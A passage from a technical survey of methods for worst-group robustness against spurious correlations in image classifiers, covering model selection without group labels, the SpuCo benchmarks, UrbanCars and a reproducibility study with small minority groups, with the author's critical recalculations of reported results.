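| Worst-class accuracy if 50% doesn't fit | 64.5% | 91.0% |

With 5% of each class in the mismatched group, worst-class accuracy selects the shortcut network, whose worst-group accuracy is 58 points lower than the robust network's. The robust network is 58 points more accurate on the mismatched group and 5 points less accurate on the other, so its worst-class accuracy is higher only if the mismatched group makes up more than $5/63$, or about 8%, of each class. Average accuracy equals worst-class accuracy here because the classes are equal in size and each network is equally accurate on every class, so class labels don't help choose between the networks.

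### Validation sets that someone has already balanced

The last row of that table describes the Waterbirds validation set, in which half of each class appears on each background. Liu and colleagues' ERM network would correctly classify about 84% of waterbirds on such a set, compared with 95% on a set with the training proportions. A 20-point improvement in accuracy on waterbirds on land raises overall waterbird accuracy by 10 points in the balanced set but by only one point in the skewed set, where noise could easily hide it.

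The 0.8-point loss on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that worst-class accuracy can detect a spurious correlation in ordinary data. NICO++ has a similar advantage, because its validation set is nearly balanced across groups, but its loss is still 5.3 points. Some of that loss may be noise, because the comparison picks the best stopping point on the test set, and with very small test groups that choice depends partly on chance.

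Leaving out Waterbirds and NICO++ only lowers the average loss from 2.4 to 2.2 points. But in most of the remaining datasets, the attribute is only weakly related to the class or has no labels. Three have a noticeable spurious correlation, and the loss is 6.9 points on CXRMultisite, 5.0 on CelebA and 1.5 on MetaShift. MetaShift's classes are nearly equal in size, as in the made-up example, but its group counts imply that the smallest group makes up about a fifth of its class, well above the example's 8% threshold. ERM also already reaches 82% on MetaShift's worst group. The benchmark has no dataset that combines equal classes, a strong spurious correlation and an equally skewed validation set, which is where worst-class accuracy should do worst.

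Waterbirds with a validation set as skewed as its training set would be a nearly direct test. GEORGE's 7-point gain from the balanced validation set is a hint, although GEORGE chooses its stopping point by worst-cluster accuracy.

### Inferred groups and partial labels

A method that infers groups in the training data can also infer them in the validation data, then select the model that performs best on its worst inferred group. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) does this by clustering the training images according to which network features tend to be active together. It assigns the validation images to the same clusters and chooses settings by cross-validation on these pseudo-groups, an approach it describes as effective on its image datasets. uLA (by Tsirigotis and colleagues) and XRM also choose settings without group labels, each using the mistakes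 of a deliberately biased network.

The CelebA results in *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) are a warning about comparisons of this kind. The paper's method, CoBalT, stops training according to its performance on the worst group it has inferred in the validation set. Without labelled validation groups, the competing methods had to use average accuracy, and many of those that infer groups did worse than ERM, though MaskTune was an exception. CoBalT still did much better than the others on the worst group when it also used average accuracy, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on its selection rule. The experiment covers one dataset, and the figures for the competing methods come from an earlier paper.

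If the clustering misses a group, that group gets no extra weight in training, and validation on the inferred groups doesn't show that the network fails on it. Selecting on labelled groups doesn't have this weakness, and worst-class accuracy at least doesn't depend on the inferred groups.

*Just Mix Once* (2022) selected models by average accuracy. Its method, JM1, finds mistakes in a similar way to JTT and then trains on blends of examples. On CUB, the source of the bird photographs in Waterbirds, JM1 without any group labels lost only about 5% compared with JTT tuned on a group-labelled validation set. The paper calls the result preliminary. Such a small loss is unusual with average accuracy, and one dataset can't establish whether it comes from the method or from the validation data.

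Labelling part of the validation set is a compromise. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) tests it using a score that mixes the two criteria:

$$\text{score}=(1-p)\cdot\text{average accuracy}+p\cdot\text{worst-group accuracy},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of group labels available and the second term uses only the labelled examples. All the methods improved as $p$ grew. The paper's own method, BR-DRO, did better than earlier ones with no labels at all ($p=0$), but not as well as it did when tuned on worst-group accuracy.

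Worst-group accuracy is also noisy when measured on only a few labelled examples. If the classes in the Waterbirds validation set are as unequal as in training, a twentieth of that set contains about seven waterbirds on land, and misclassifying one of them lowers that group's accuracy by 14 percentage points. This probably explains why JTT's worst-group accuracy dropped to 76.0% when Liu and colleagues tuned it on so few images.

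*ShakyPrepend* (2026) reports the same problem in multi-group learning, where a single predictor has to do well on many groups at once. It compared tuning by worst-group loss with tuning by total loss, with 20 runs at each of two sample sizes. With 26,000 training points, tuning by each loss gave better results on that loss. With 260, tuning by worst-group loss was unreliable, especially for the Sleeping Expert algorithm. The paper recommends tuning for the metric that matters in the application when there is enough validation data, and considering total loss when there isn't. Total loss needs no group labels, so a label-free criterion can be the better choice when validation data is scarce. This advice addresses only noise, however, and total loss gives a rare group almost no weight no matter how much data is used to compute it.

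### What recent comparisons do

Many newer papers still use group labels to select models. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, list which of their baselines use group labels in training, in held-out data or nowhere. ERM and Mixup use none, but the paper states that "all methods ultimately rely on group information for final model selection", because it picks every method's final checkpoint by worst-group accuracy. This describes the paper's own protocol, in which every method has group labels for both training and validation data, but models can be selected without them. For example, To and colleagues and Gourabathina and colleagues both reported results without any group labels, and Gourabathina and colleagues chose their models by worst-class accuracy.

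Park and colleagues' method, SCER, adds two terms to the group DRO loss. It takes the mean of the network's features for each group and computes two directions from these means. $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ is the average difference between groups with the same class and different attributes, and $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ is the average difference between groups with different classes and the same attribute. The full loss is

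$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{group DRO}}+\lambda_{\text{spur}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{spur}}-\lambda_{\text{core}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{core}},\qquad \mathcal L_{\bullet}=\mathrm{cor}(\beta,\Delta_{\bullet})\,\lVert\Delta_{\bullet}\rVert_\Sigma .$$

Here $\beta$ is the classifier's weights, $\mathrm{cor}$ is how closely they line up with a direction, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\Sigma$ is a length that takes the spread of the features into account. The loss thus discourages the classifier from using the background direction and encourages it to use the bird direction. Park and colleagues motivate this with a theorem for two classes and two attribute values. If each group is a Gaussian cloud with the same spread, and the two groups that break the correlation almost never occur in training, the worst-group error of an ERM classifier is usually

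$$\Phi\big(\tfrac12\mathcal L_{\text{spur}}-\tfrac12\mathcal L_{\text{core}}\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The theorem uses signed differences between the group means, but the method takes their absolute values coordinate by coordinate, so the theorem motivates the loss without quite justifying it.

With group labels throughout, SCER reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds, 91.4% on CelebA, 86.7% on MetaShift, 74.0% on CivilComments and 76.8% on MultiNLI. It beat group DRO in Yang and colleagues' runs with labels by 12.6 points on Waterbirds (where their group DRO is unusually weak), 3.4 on CivilComments and less than three on each of the others. Yang and colleagues chose models on the test set, so selection should not have put group DRO at a disadvantage.

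SCER can also use inferred groups. Park and colleagues combined it with the environments from EIIL on coloured digits, where the colour that goes with each class in training mostly goes with the other class in the test set. A quarter of the class labels are wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape can score at most about 75%. EIIL with SCER reached an average accuracy of 72.6 ± 5.5%, compared with 68.2 ± 7.0% for EIIL with group DRO. The inferred environments matched the true groups over 95% of the time, much more often than GEORGE's clusters did on photographs. The data description lists no validation images for this experiment, so any tuning must have used the training images or the test set. The experiment therefore leaves open how to choose the method's settings without group labels, even though training doesn't need them.

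### Worst-group accuracy against precision

All the criteria so far try to find the network with the best worst-group accuracy, which may not be the best network to use. Worst-group accuracy is a kind of recall, since it measures how many of a group's members the network classifies correctly. Precision measures how many of the examples that the network puts in a class really belong there. If a class makes up a fraction $r$ of the data, and the network recognizes a fraction $R$ of it and wrongly adds a fraction $F$ of everything else, then

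$$\text{precision}=\frac{rR}{rR+(1-r)F}.$$

When $r$ is small, even a modest $F$ can produce more wrong rare-class predictions than correct ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays belong to a rare class, roughly the imbalance in CheXpert. A network that correctly labels 40 of the 100 as rare and wrongly adds 18 of the other 900 has a precision of 69%. A network with 75% accuracy on both classes correctly labels 75 of the 100 but wrongly adds 225 others, so its precision is 25%. The second network still has much higher worst-class accuracy, 75% compared with 40%.

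Yang and colleagues found a strong negative linear correlation between worst-group accuracy and the lowest precision of any class on the datasets they plotted, and they call the trade-off fundamental. Group DRO's gain on CelebA, which came with a drop in precision, fits this pattern. In their Waterbirds results, however, group DRO improves on ERM in both measures. With group labels, worst-group accuracy rises from 69.1% to 78.6% and the lowest precision from 60.7% to 70.9%. Group DRO's average accuracy is also higher there, because the test set has as many mismatched birds as matched ones in each class. The trade-off therefore depends on the test data as well as the method, and it should be worst when the gains come from predicting a rare class more often.

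They also count calibration error among the measures that conflict with worst-group accuracy, because the two are negatively correlated. But lower calibration error is better, so the negative correlation means the two measures improve together. On Waterbirds, for example, calibration error was 12.9 for ERM and 9.1 for group DRO.

Precision needs no group labels, so anyone with class labels can check it before choosing a model. But selecting for it lowers worst-group accuracy. Stopping where the worst class's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was highest lost 4.5 points of worst-group accuracy on average, compared with 2.4 for worst-class accuracy. On CelebA it lost 13.4 points instead of 5.0. The benefit of higher precision depends on which errors it prevents. On CheXpert, the two classes are "no illness" and everything else. If "no illness" is the rare class, low precision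 means telling sick patients that they are healthy. If illness is the rare class, it means false alarms.

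## Harder test sets for inferred groups and for group labels

Most worst-group results so far come from datasets with few classes, few groups and one attribute that a network learns almost at once, such as a water background. These datasets suit JTT and EIIL, which need a network that relies on the attribute early in training. They also suit group DRO, which needs a label for every attribute that matters and enough examples of every group. Newer test sets make each of these requirements harder to meet.

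### The SpuCo datasets and methods

In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) trained over 5,000 models on Waterbirds, CelebA, UrbanCars and two new datasets of their own. Their benchmark is called SpuCo.

In the first new dataset, SpuCoSun, the class is the kind of place in a photograph (recreational, residential, cultural or infrastructure), and the attribute is a computer-generated object pasted into the middle. In training, 98.5% of the images in each class contain the matching kind of object: sports equipment for recreational scenes, fruit and vegetables for residential, baked goods for cultural and containers for infrastructure. Each of the other three kinds appears in 0.5% of the class, so there are 16 groups. Joshi and colleagues give 28,092 as the number of training images per class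 in one place and as the total in another. The total fits their other dataset sizes and would leave about 35 images in each minority group.

The other new dataset, SpuCoAnimals, sorts ImageNet photographs into landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. The birds appear on land or water and the dogs indoors or outdoors, which makes eight groups. Each class has 10,000 training images with its usual background and 500 with the other.

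The eight methods differ in where they use group labels:

- JTT, EIIL and SPARE train without them. SPARE trains an ordinary network for an epoch or two, clusters its outputs within each class, and then trains a new network with sampling that balances the clusters.
- SSA and DFR train on a validation set with group labels. SSA learns to predict groups from it and uses its confident predictions as labels for the training set, while DFR refits the last layer.
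- Group balancing, group DRO and PDE use group labels on the whole training set. PDE starts from a small balanced subset and gradually adds the rest of the data.

Joshi and colleagues tuned every method, including ERM, on worst-group validation accuracy, trying 16 random combinations of settings for each. The results for JTT, EIIL and SPARE therefore still depend on group labels for model selection.

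### When group inference fails

Group inference methods such as JTT, SPARE and EIIL build their groups from the outputs of a briefly trained network, whose predictions follow whichever feature lowers the loss fastest. If that feature is the pasted object, the network gets nearly all the majority images right and nearly all the minority images wrong, because a minority image contains an object that goes with another class. These methods therefore need the early network to depend on the object more than on the scene.

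Suppose instead that the network learns the object slowly. Its early predictions then depend partly on the scene, so it gets some minority images right, and these end up with the majority. It also gets some majority images wrong. Let $s$ be the share of images on which the early network follows the object, and let $a$ be its accuracy when it follows the scene. JTT's error set then contains

$$s+(1-s)(1-a)\ \text{of the minority images and}\ (1-s)(1-a)\ \text{of the majority images.}$$

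In SpuCoSun a class has about 105 minority and 6,918 majority images. With $s=1$, the error set is exactly the 105 minority images. With $s=0.7$ and $a=0.8$, it contains about 80 of them (76%) and about 415 majority images. If JTT counts each image in the error set 100 times, the minority's share of an epoch falls from 60% to 14%. These values of $s$ and $a$ are made up, but they show that when the majority is this large, only partial dependence on the scene can leave the error set made up mostly of majority images.

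Training the first network for longer helps only partly, because the network eventually fits the minority images too. The useful period before that happens is shorter when the network learns the attribute slowly.

To test this, Joshi and colleagues made two versions of SpuCoSun that differ only in their objects. For example, the sports equipment is all golf balls in the fast version, while the slow version has basketballs, golf balls and tennis balls. A network takes longer to learn the more varied objects. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

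| Method | Group labels used in training | Slow version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 29.3 | 21.9 |
| JTT | none | 55.8 | 63.5 |
| SPARE | none | 62.2 | 66.3 |
| EIIL | none | 65.9 | 64.4 |
| SSA | validation set | 68.7 | 66.0 |
| DFR | validation set | 67.3 | 68.2 |
| Group balancing | training set | 69.9 | 64.4 |
| Group DRO | training set | 65.5 | 64.7 |
| PDE | training set | 67.6 | 66.0 |

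In the fast version, the three methods that infer groups average 64.7%, and the three with fully labelled training data average 65.0%. In the slow version, the averages are 61.3% and 67.7%. A little over half of the increase in the gap comes from the inference methods doing worse, and the rest comes from the labelled methods doing better.

The effect also differs a lot between methods. JTT loses 7.7 points and SPARE 4.1, but EIIL gains 1.5. In the slow version, EIIL is 1.7 points behind PDE, and both results have standard deviations of about one point, though Joshi and colleagues write that EIIL falls far behind methods such as PDE. EIIL trains with group DRO on its inferred groups, and it matches group DRO with the true groups in both versions.

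Joshi and colleagues also plotted, but did not tabulate, the share of minority images that each method placed in the majority. This share was larger in the slow version. In further plots, worst-group accuracy was higher when the inferred groups were more accurate. They therefore suggest tuning the inference step by checking the inferred groups against a labelled validation set. They estimate that this would cut the compute needed for tuning by a factor of about 100, though it would still require labels.

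A simpler explanation for part of the failure is that groups were inferred too early in training. The search ranges listed for SpuCoAnimals allow only one or two epochs before inference, and the best settings for SpuCoSun all fall in the same range. A slowly learned attribute might need more epochs, so the experiment doesn't show that inferring groups later would also fail.

### More groups and more classes

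These are the worst-group accuracies on all five datasets, with the slow version of SpuCoSun:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | SpuCoAnimals | SpuCoSun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes / groups | 2 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 2 / 8 | 4 / 8 | 4 / 16 |
| ERM | 80.1 | 78.7 | 56.8 | 39.0 | 29.3 |
| JTT | 83.1 | 81.5 | 68.3 | 57.4 | 55.8 |
| SPARE | 91.6 | 86.5 | 80.5 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| EIIL | 83.5 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 64.9 | 65.9 |
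| SSA | 85.1 | 89.4 | 78.7 | 64.4 | 68.7 |
| DFR | 90.6 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 66.5 | 67.3 |
| Group balancing | 88.1 | 88.6 | 82.7 | 69.9 | 69.9 |
| Group DRO | 85.7 | 89.4 | 78.9 | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| PDE | 90.3 | 91.0 | 84.3 | 70.1 | 67.6 |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that group balancing beats group DRO on every dataset, but on CelebA group DRO is 0.8 points ahead. Group balancing also has the same results on SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun (69.9% worst-group accuracy and 79.1% average accuracy), which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

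Their main finding is that the difference between average and worst-group accuracy grows almost linearly with the number of groups. They report a difference of at most 5 points with four groups, nearly 10 with eight and 18 with sixteen. But averaging the eight methods in their own results gives 5, 13 and 15 points, with most of the increase between four and eight groups.

They offer two explanations. Settings that suit one weak group may not suit another, which makes tuning harder. And when a class has several minority groups, group DRO can give them very different weights even if they are the same size, and may then overfit one of them. This can't happen on Waterbirds, where each class has only one minority group.

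Chance also lowers the worst-group score when there are many groups, as it does on NICO++. SpuCoSun has about 250 test images per group. A classifier with a true accuracy of 76% in all 16 groups would typically score about 71% on its worst one, so chance accounts for about a third of the 15-point difference.

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't vary the number of groups without changing other things. One such change is the network. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for the three older datasets and one pretrained with CLIP for the new ones, to avoid images the network had already seen. They trained only the final projection layer of the CLIP network. This could lower accuracy on the new datasets however many groups they have.

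They also think the number of classes matters. UrbanCars and SpuCoAnimals both have eight groups, but methods with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower average accuracy only on SpuCoAnimals, which has four classes. They argue that with more classes, the choice of which minority examples to upweight matters more because the network has to learn a harder task from them.

On SpuCoSun, some loss of average accuracy is unavoidable. ERM averages 96.0% because it uses the object, which matches the class in 98.5% of cases. A network that Joshi and colleagues trained on photographs with the central area blacked out averaged 76.8%. Group balancing, group DRO and PDE average between 77.7% and 79.1%, about what we would expect from networks that don't use the object.

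### Two spurious attributes at once

UrbanCars comes from Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The task is to tell urban cars from country cars, and there are two spurious attributes, the background and a second object beside the car. According to *ExMap* (2024), which describes a method for inferring groups from heatmaps, the training set has 4,000 images per class. Each attribute independently matches the class 95% of the time, which gives these proportions:

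| In each class | Share | Training images (about) |
|---|---|---|
| Background and object both match | 90.25% | 3,610 |
| Only the background matches | 4.75% | 190 |
| Only the object matches | 4.75% | 190 |
| Neither matches | 0.25% | 10 |

Suppose that someone labels only the backgrounds and balances the four combinations of class and background. The background then no longer predicts the class, but the object still matches it in 95% of the images in every labelled group. A classifier that uses only the object would score 95% on its worst labelled group if the validation data had the training proportions, but zero on images where the object doesn't match the class. Group DRO with the same labels has the same problem, since this classifier would have a low loss on every group.

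Li and colleagues report a worse problem, in which reducing a network's reliance on one attribute can increase its reliance on another. They call this a Whac-A-Mole dilemma. It plausibly happens because of how networks learn. The gradient of the loss on an example is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. If the background alone brings $p$ to 0.95, little gradient remains for learning the object. If balancing makes the background useless and $p$ drops to 0.5, the gradient is ten times as large, and learning the object becomes the easiest way to reduce the loss.

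*MiMu* (2025) found a similar trade-off with backgrounds and watermarks. Networks trained with a spurious background did worst on changed images, and those trained with a spurious watermark did better. Networks trained with both fell in between, which *MiMu* attributes to less reliance on the background.

Li and colleagues found that vision models struggled with several spurious attributes regardless of architecture, training set or form of supervision, and that even methods designed to remove spurious correlations struggled. But by tuning the methods more carefully, Joshi and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars above the figures of Li and colleagues by 23% on average and by up to 37%. PDE reached 84.3% and SPARE 80.5%, compared with 56.8% for ERM.

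But those results don't show that labels for one attribute are enough. The methods that used labelled training data had labels for all eight groups, and so did the validation set on which Joshi and colleagues tuned every method. That validation set is also balanced, so neither attribute matches in roughly 250 of its 999 images, compared with about 20 images in the training set. Someone who knew of only one attribute couldn't build such a validation set, or see from worst-group accuracy that the network had switched to relying on the other.

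### Eight images in a minority group

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, removed the comfort of a large validation set. Most of their datasets have 800 training and 200 validation images, with only eight and two images, respectively, in each minority group. The validation set is as skewed as the training set. They used five tasks:

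- Squares is synthetic. The class is the brightness of a small square and the attribute is the brightness of the background.
- CelebA Smiling has a watermark whose opacity goes with smiling.
- CelebA Blond has the usual task and attribute, hair colour and gender.
- Camelyon17 has images of healthy and cancerous tissue from two hospitals, whose images differ in colour.
- Follicles has 1,507 images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, and the attribute is their size. Delzer and Bender kept its natural proportions, so its minority groups are larger.

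The first four tasks come in two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class has that class's usual attribute value, so there are two minority groups. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the two attribute values and the other is split 98 to 2, so there is only one minority group.

Delzer and Bender trained an 18-layer network from scratch on each dataset with ERM and then applied every method to that same biased network. The methods received different help:

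| Method | Help besides the biased network and its data |
|---|---|
| DFR | Group labels for a balanced subset of the training data (32 images, or 372 for Follicles) and for validation |
| Group DRO | Group labels for all training and validation images |
| P-ClArC and RR-ClArC | Attribute labels within one class, and group labels for validation |
| CFKD | No group labels, but a teacher network trained on a group-balanced version of the dataset |

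The two ClArC methods look for the direction in the network's feature space that represents the attribute. Within one class, they compute how the features $a$ vary with the attribute label $q$, or train a linear classifier to separate the two attribute values:

$$v=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(a,q)}{\operatorname{var}(q)} .$$

P-ClArC removes this direction from the features. RR-ClArC keeps the features and adds a term to the loss that penalizes the network if its output changes along $v$:

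$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\big(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

Here $f$ is the output that the later layers compute from $a$. This resembles SCER's penalty on the spurious direction, but RR-ClArC doesn't require averaging the loss over a tiny group.

CFKD creates new training images by having a generator edit each image slightly until the biased network changes its prediction. The teacher then classifies the edited image. Suppose the generator takes a face that isn't smiling and makes the watermark bolder, and the network now predicts a smile. The teacher still classifies the face as not smiling, so CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with that label. The image belongs to a minority group that had only eight examples.

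These are the worst-group accuracies when the methods that use group labels had the true ones:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
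| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Mean | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

On average, CFKD gains 41 points over the uncorrected network, RR-ClArC 38, group DRO 26 and DFR 14. The order is the same for the average of the four group accuracies, which Delzer and Bender used to choose models, with 84.1% for CFKD, 78.9% for RR-ClArC, 71.3% for group DRO and 68.8% for DFR. But on asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy and group DRO was best by ten points, and DFR was best on Follicles, where it had many more images to train on.

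The comparison puts group DRO and DFR at a disadvantage. Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch, and DFR normally uses held-out data. Here both methods started from biased networks, most of which already fitted every training image, so the loss they try to reduce was close to zero from the start. CFKD also got a lot of help from a teacher that could classify unusual images correctly. A human expert could replace the teacher, but would have to judge thousands of edited images. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers.

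RR-ClArC may benefit from relying less on the minority group. In the asymmetric datasets, it can estimate the attribute direction from the evenly split class, which has about 200 training images for each attribute value. It did better on the asymmetric version than on the symmetric one for three of the four tasks.

The tiny validation sets also make the results very noisy. With two images in a minority group, one image changes the average group accuracy by 12.5 points. A model that is right on 40% of a minority group has a 16% chance of getting both images right. If 20 such models had independent results, there would be a 97% chance that at least one got both right. Delzer and Bender saw this noise on asymmetric CelebA Blond, where the P-ClArC setting with the best validation score did not do best on the test set.

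They then repeated the experiments with groups inferred by SpRAy, which makes a heatmap of the pixels behind each prediction and clusters the heatmaps. They had to pick out the clusters by eye, because automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels. On Squares, at least 82% of the images in each inferred group belonged there. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, only six of the 30 images that SpRAy put in one minority group belonged there. It found no usable groups for CelebA Blond, where the heatmaps clustered by background colour instead of gender. In Camelyon17, a black bar on some images had a similar effect.

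Group inference can miss a minority group that is too small, even if the network clearly relies on the attribute. The group's few examples don't form a cluster of their own, and some other pattern in the data stands out more.

Yet poor labels did not always lead to poor results. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, group DRO scored 40.8% with SpRAy's labels and 4.8% with the true ones. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals to unreliable model selection, which seems right, since wrong labels shouldn't help. On asymmetric Camelyon17, group DRO did worse with SpRAy's labels (38.6%) than with the true ones (75.6%).

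### Group labels as an upper limit

Results like these make it hard to treat group DRO with true labels as an upper bound on accuracy. Having group labels can't lower the best possible accuracy, but a particular training method can use them poorly. Even on Waterbirds, SPARE scored 91.6%, higher than every method in Joshi and colleagues' comparison that used group labels on the training set.

On SpuCoSun they measured a limit another way, by training ERM on data without the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy was 82.8% on the original scenes, with no object pasted in, and 71.3% with the central area blacked out. They conclude that even methods with group labels have significant room for improvement. The blacked-out version is the closer comparison, because a pasted object also hides part of the scene, though not the whole central area. Group balancing, at 69.9%, was within two points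 of that 71.3% limit.

That limit applies only to one network, however. When Joshi and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, also pretrained with CLIP, the worst-group accuracies on the slow and fast versions were much higher:

| Method with a vision transformer | Group labels used in training | Slow version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 47.8 | 38.6 |
| SPARE | none | 86.1 | 84.7 |
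| EIIL | none | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| DFR | validation set | 87.9 | 89.2 |
| Group balancing | training set | 77.7 | 78.9 |
| PDE | training set | 89.2 | 87.5 |

SPARE and EIIL both beat group balancing here, by 8.4 and 5.4 points on the slow version. On that version, SPARE closes 128% of the gap if group balancing is the oracle and 93% if PDE is. SPARE also does slightly better on the slow version than on the fast one, the opposite of its result with the ResNet-50, so the difficulty of slowly learned attributes also depends on the network.

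An oracle result is therefore a limit only for methods that use the same network, training images and labelled attributes, and only if the oracle method uses its labels well. CFKD beat group DRO by 38 points on symmetric Squares because it added images to groups that had only eight images, whereas labels only identify existing images. The best of several labelled methods is a better reference for a new method than group DRO alone, along with a network trained on data without the spurious attribute where it can be removed.
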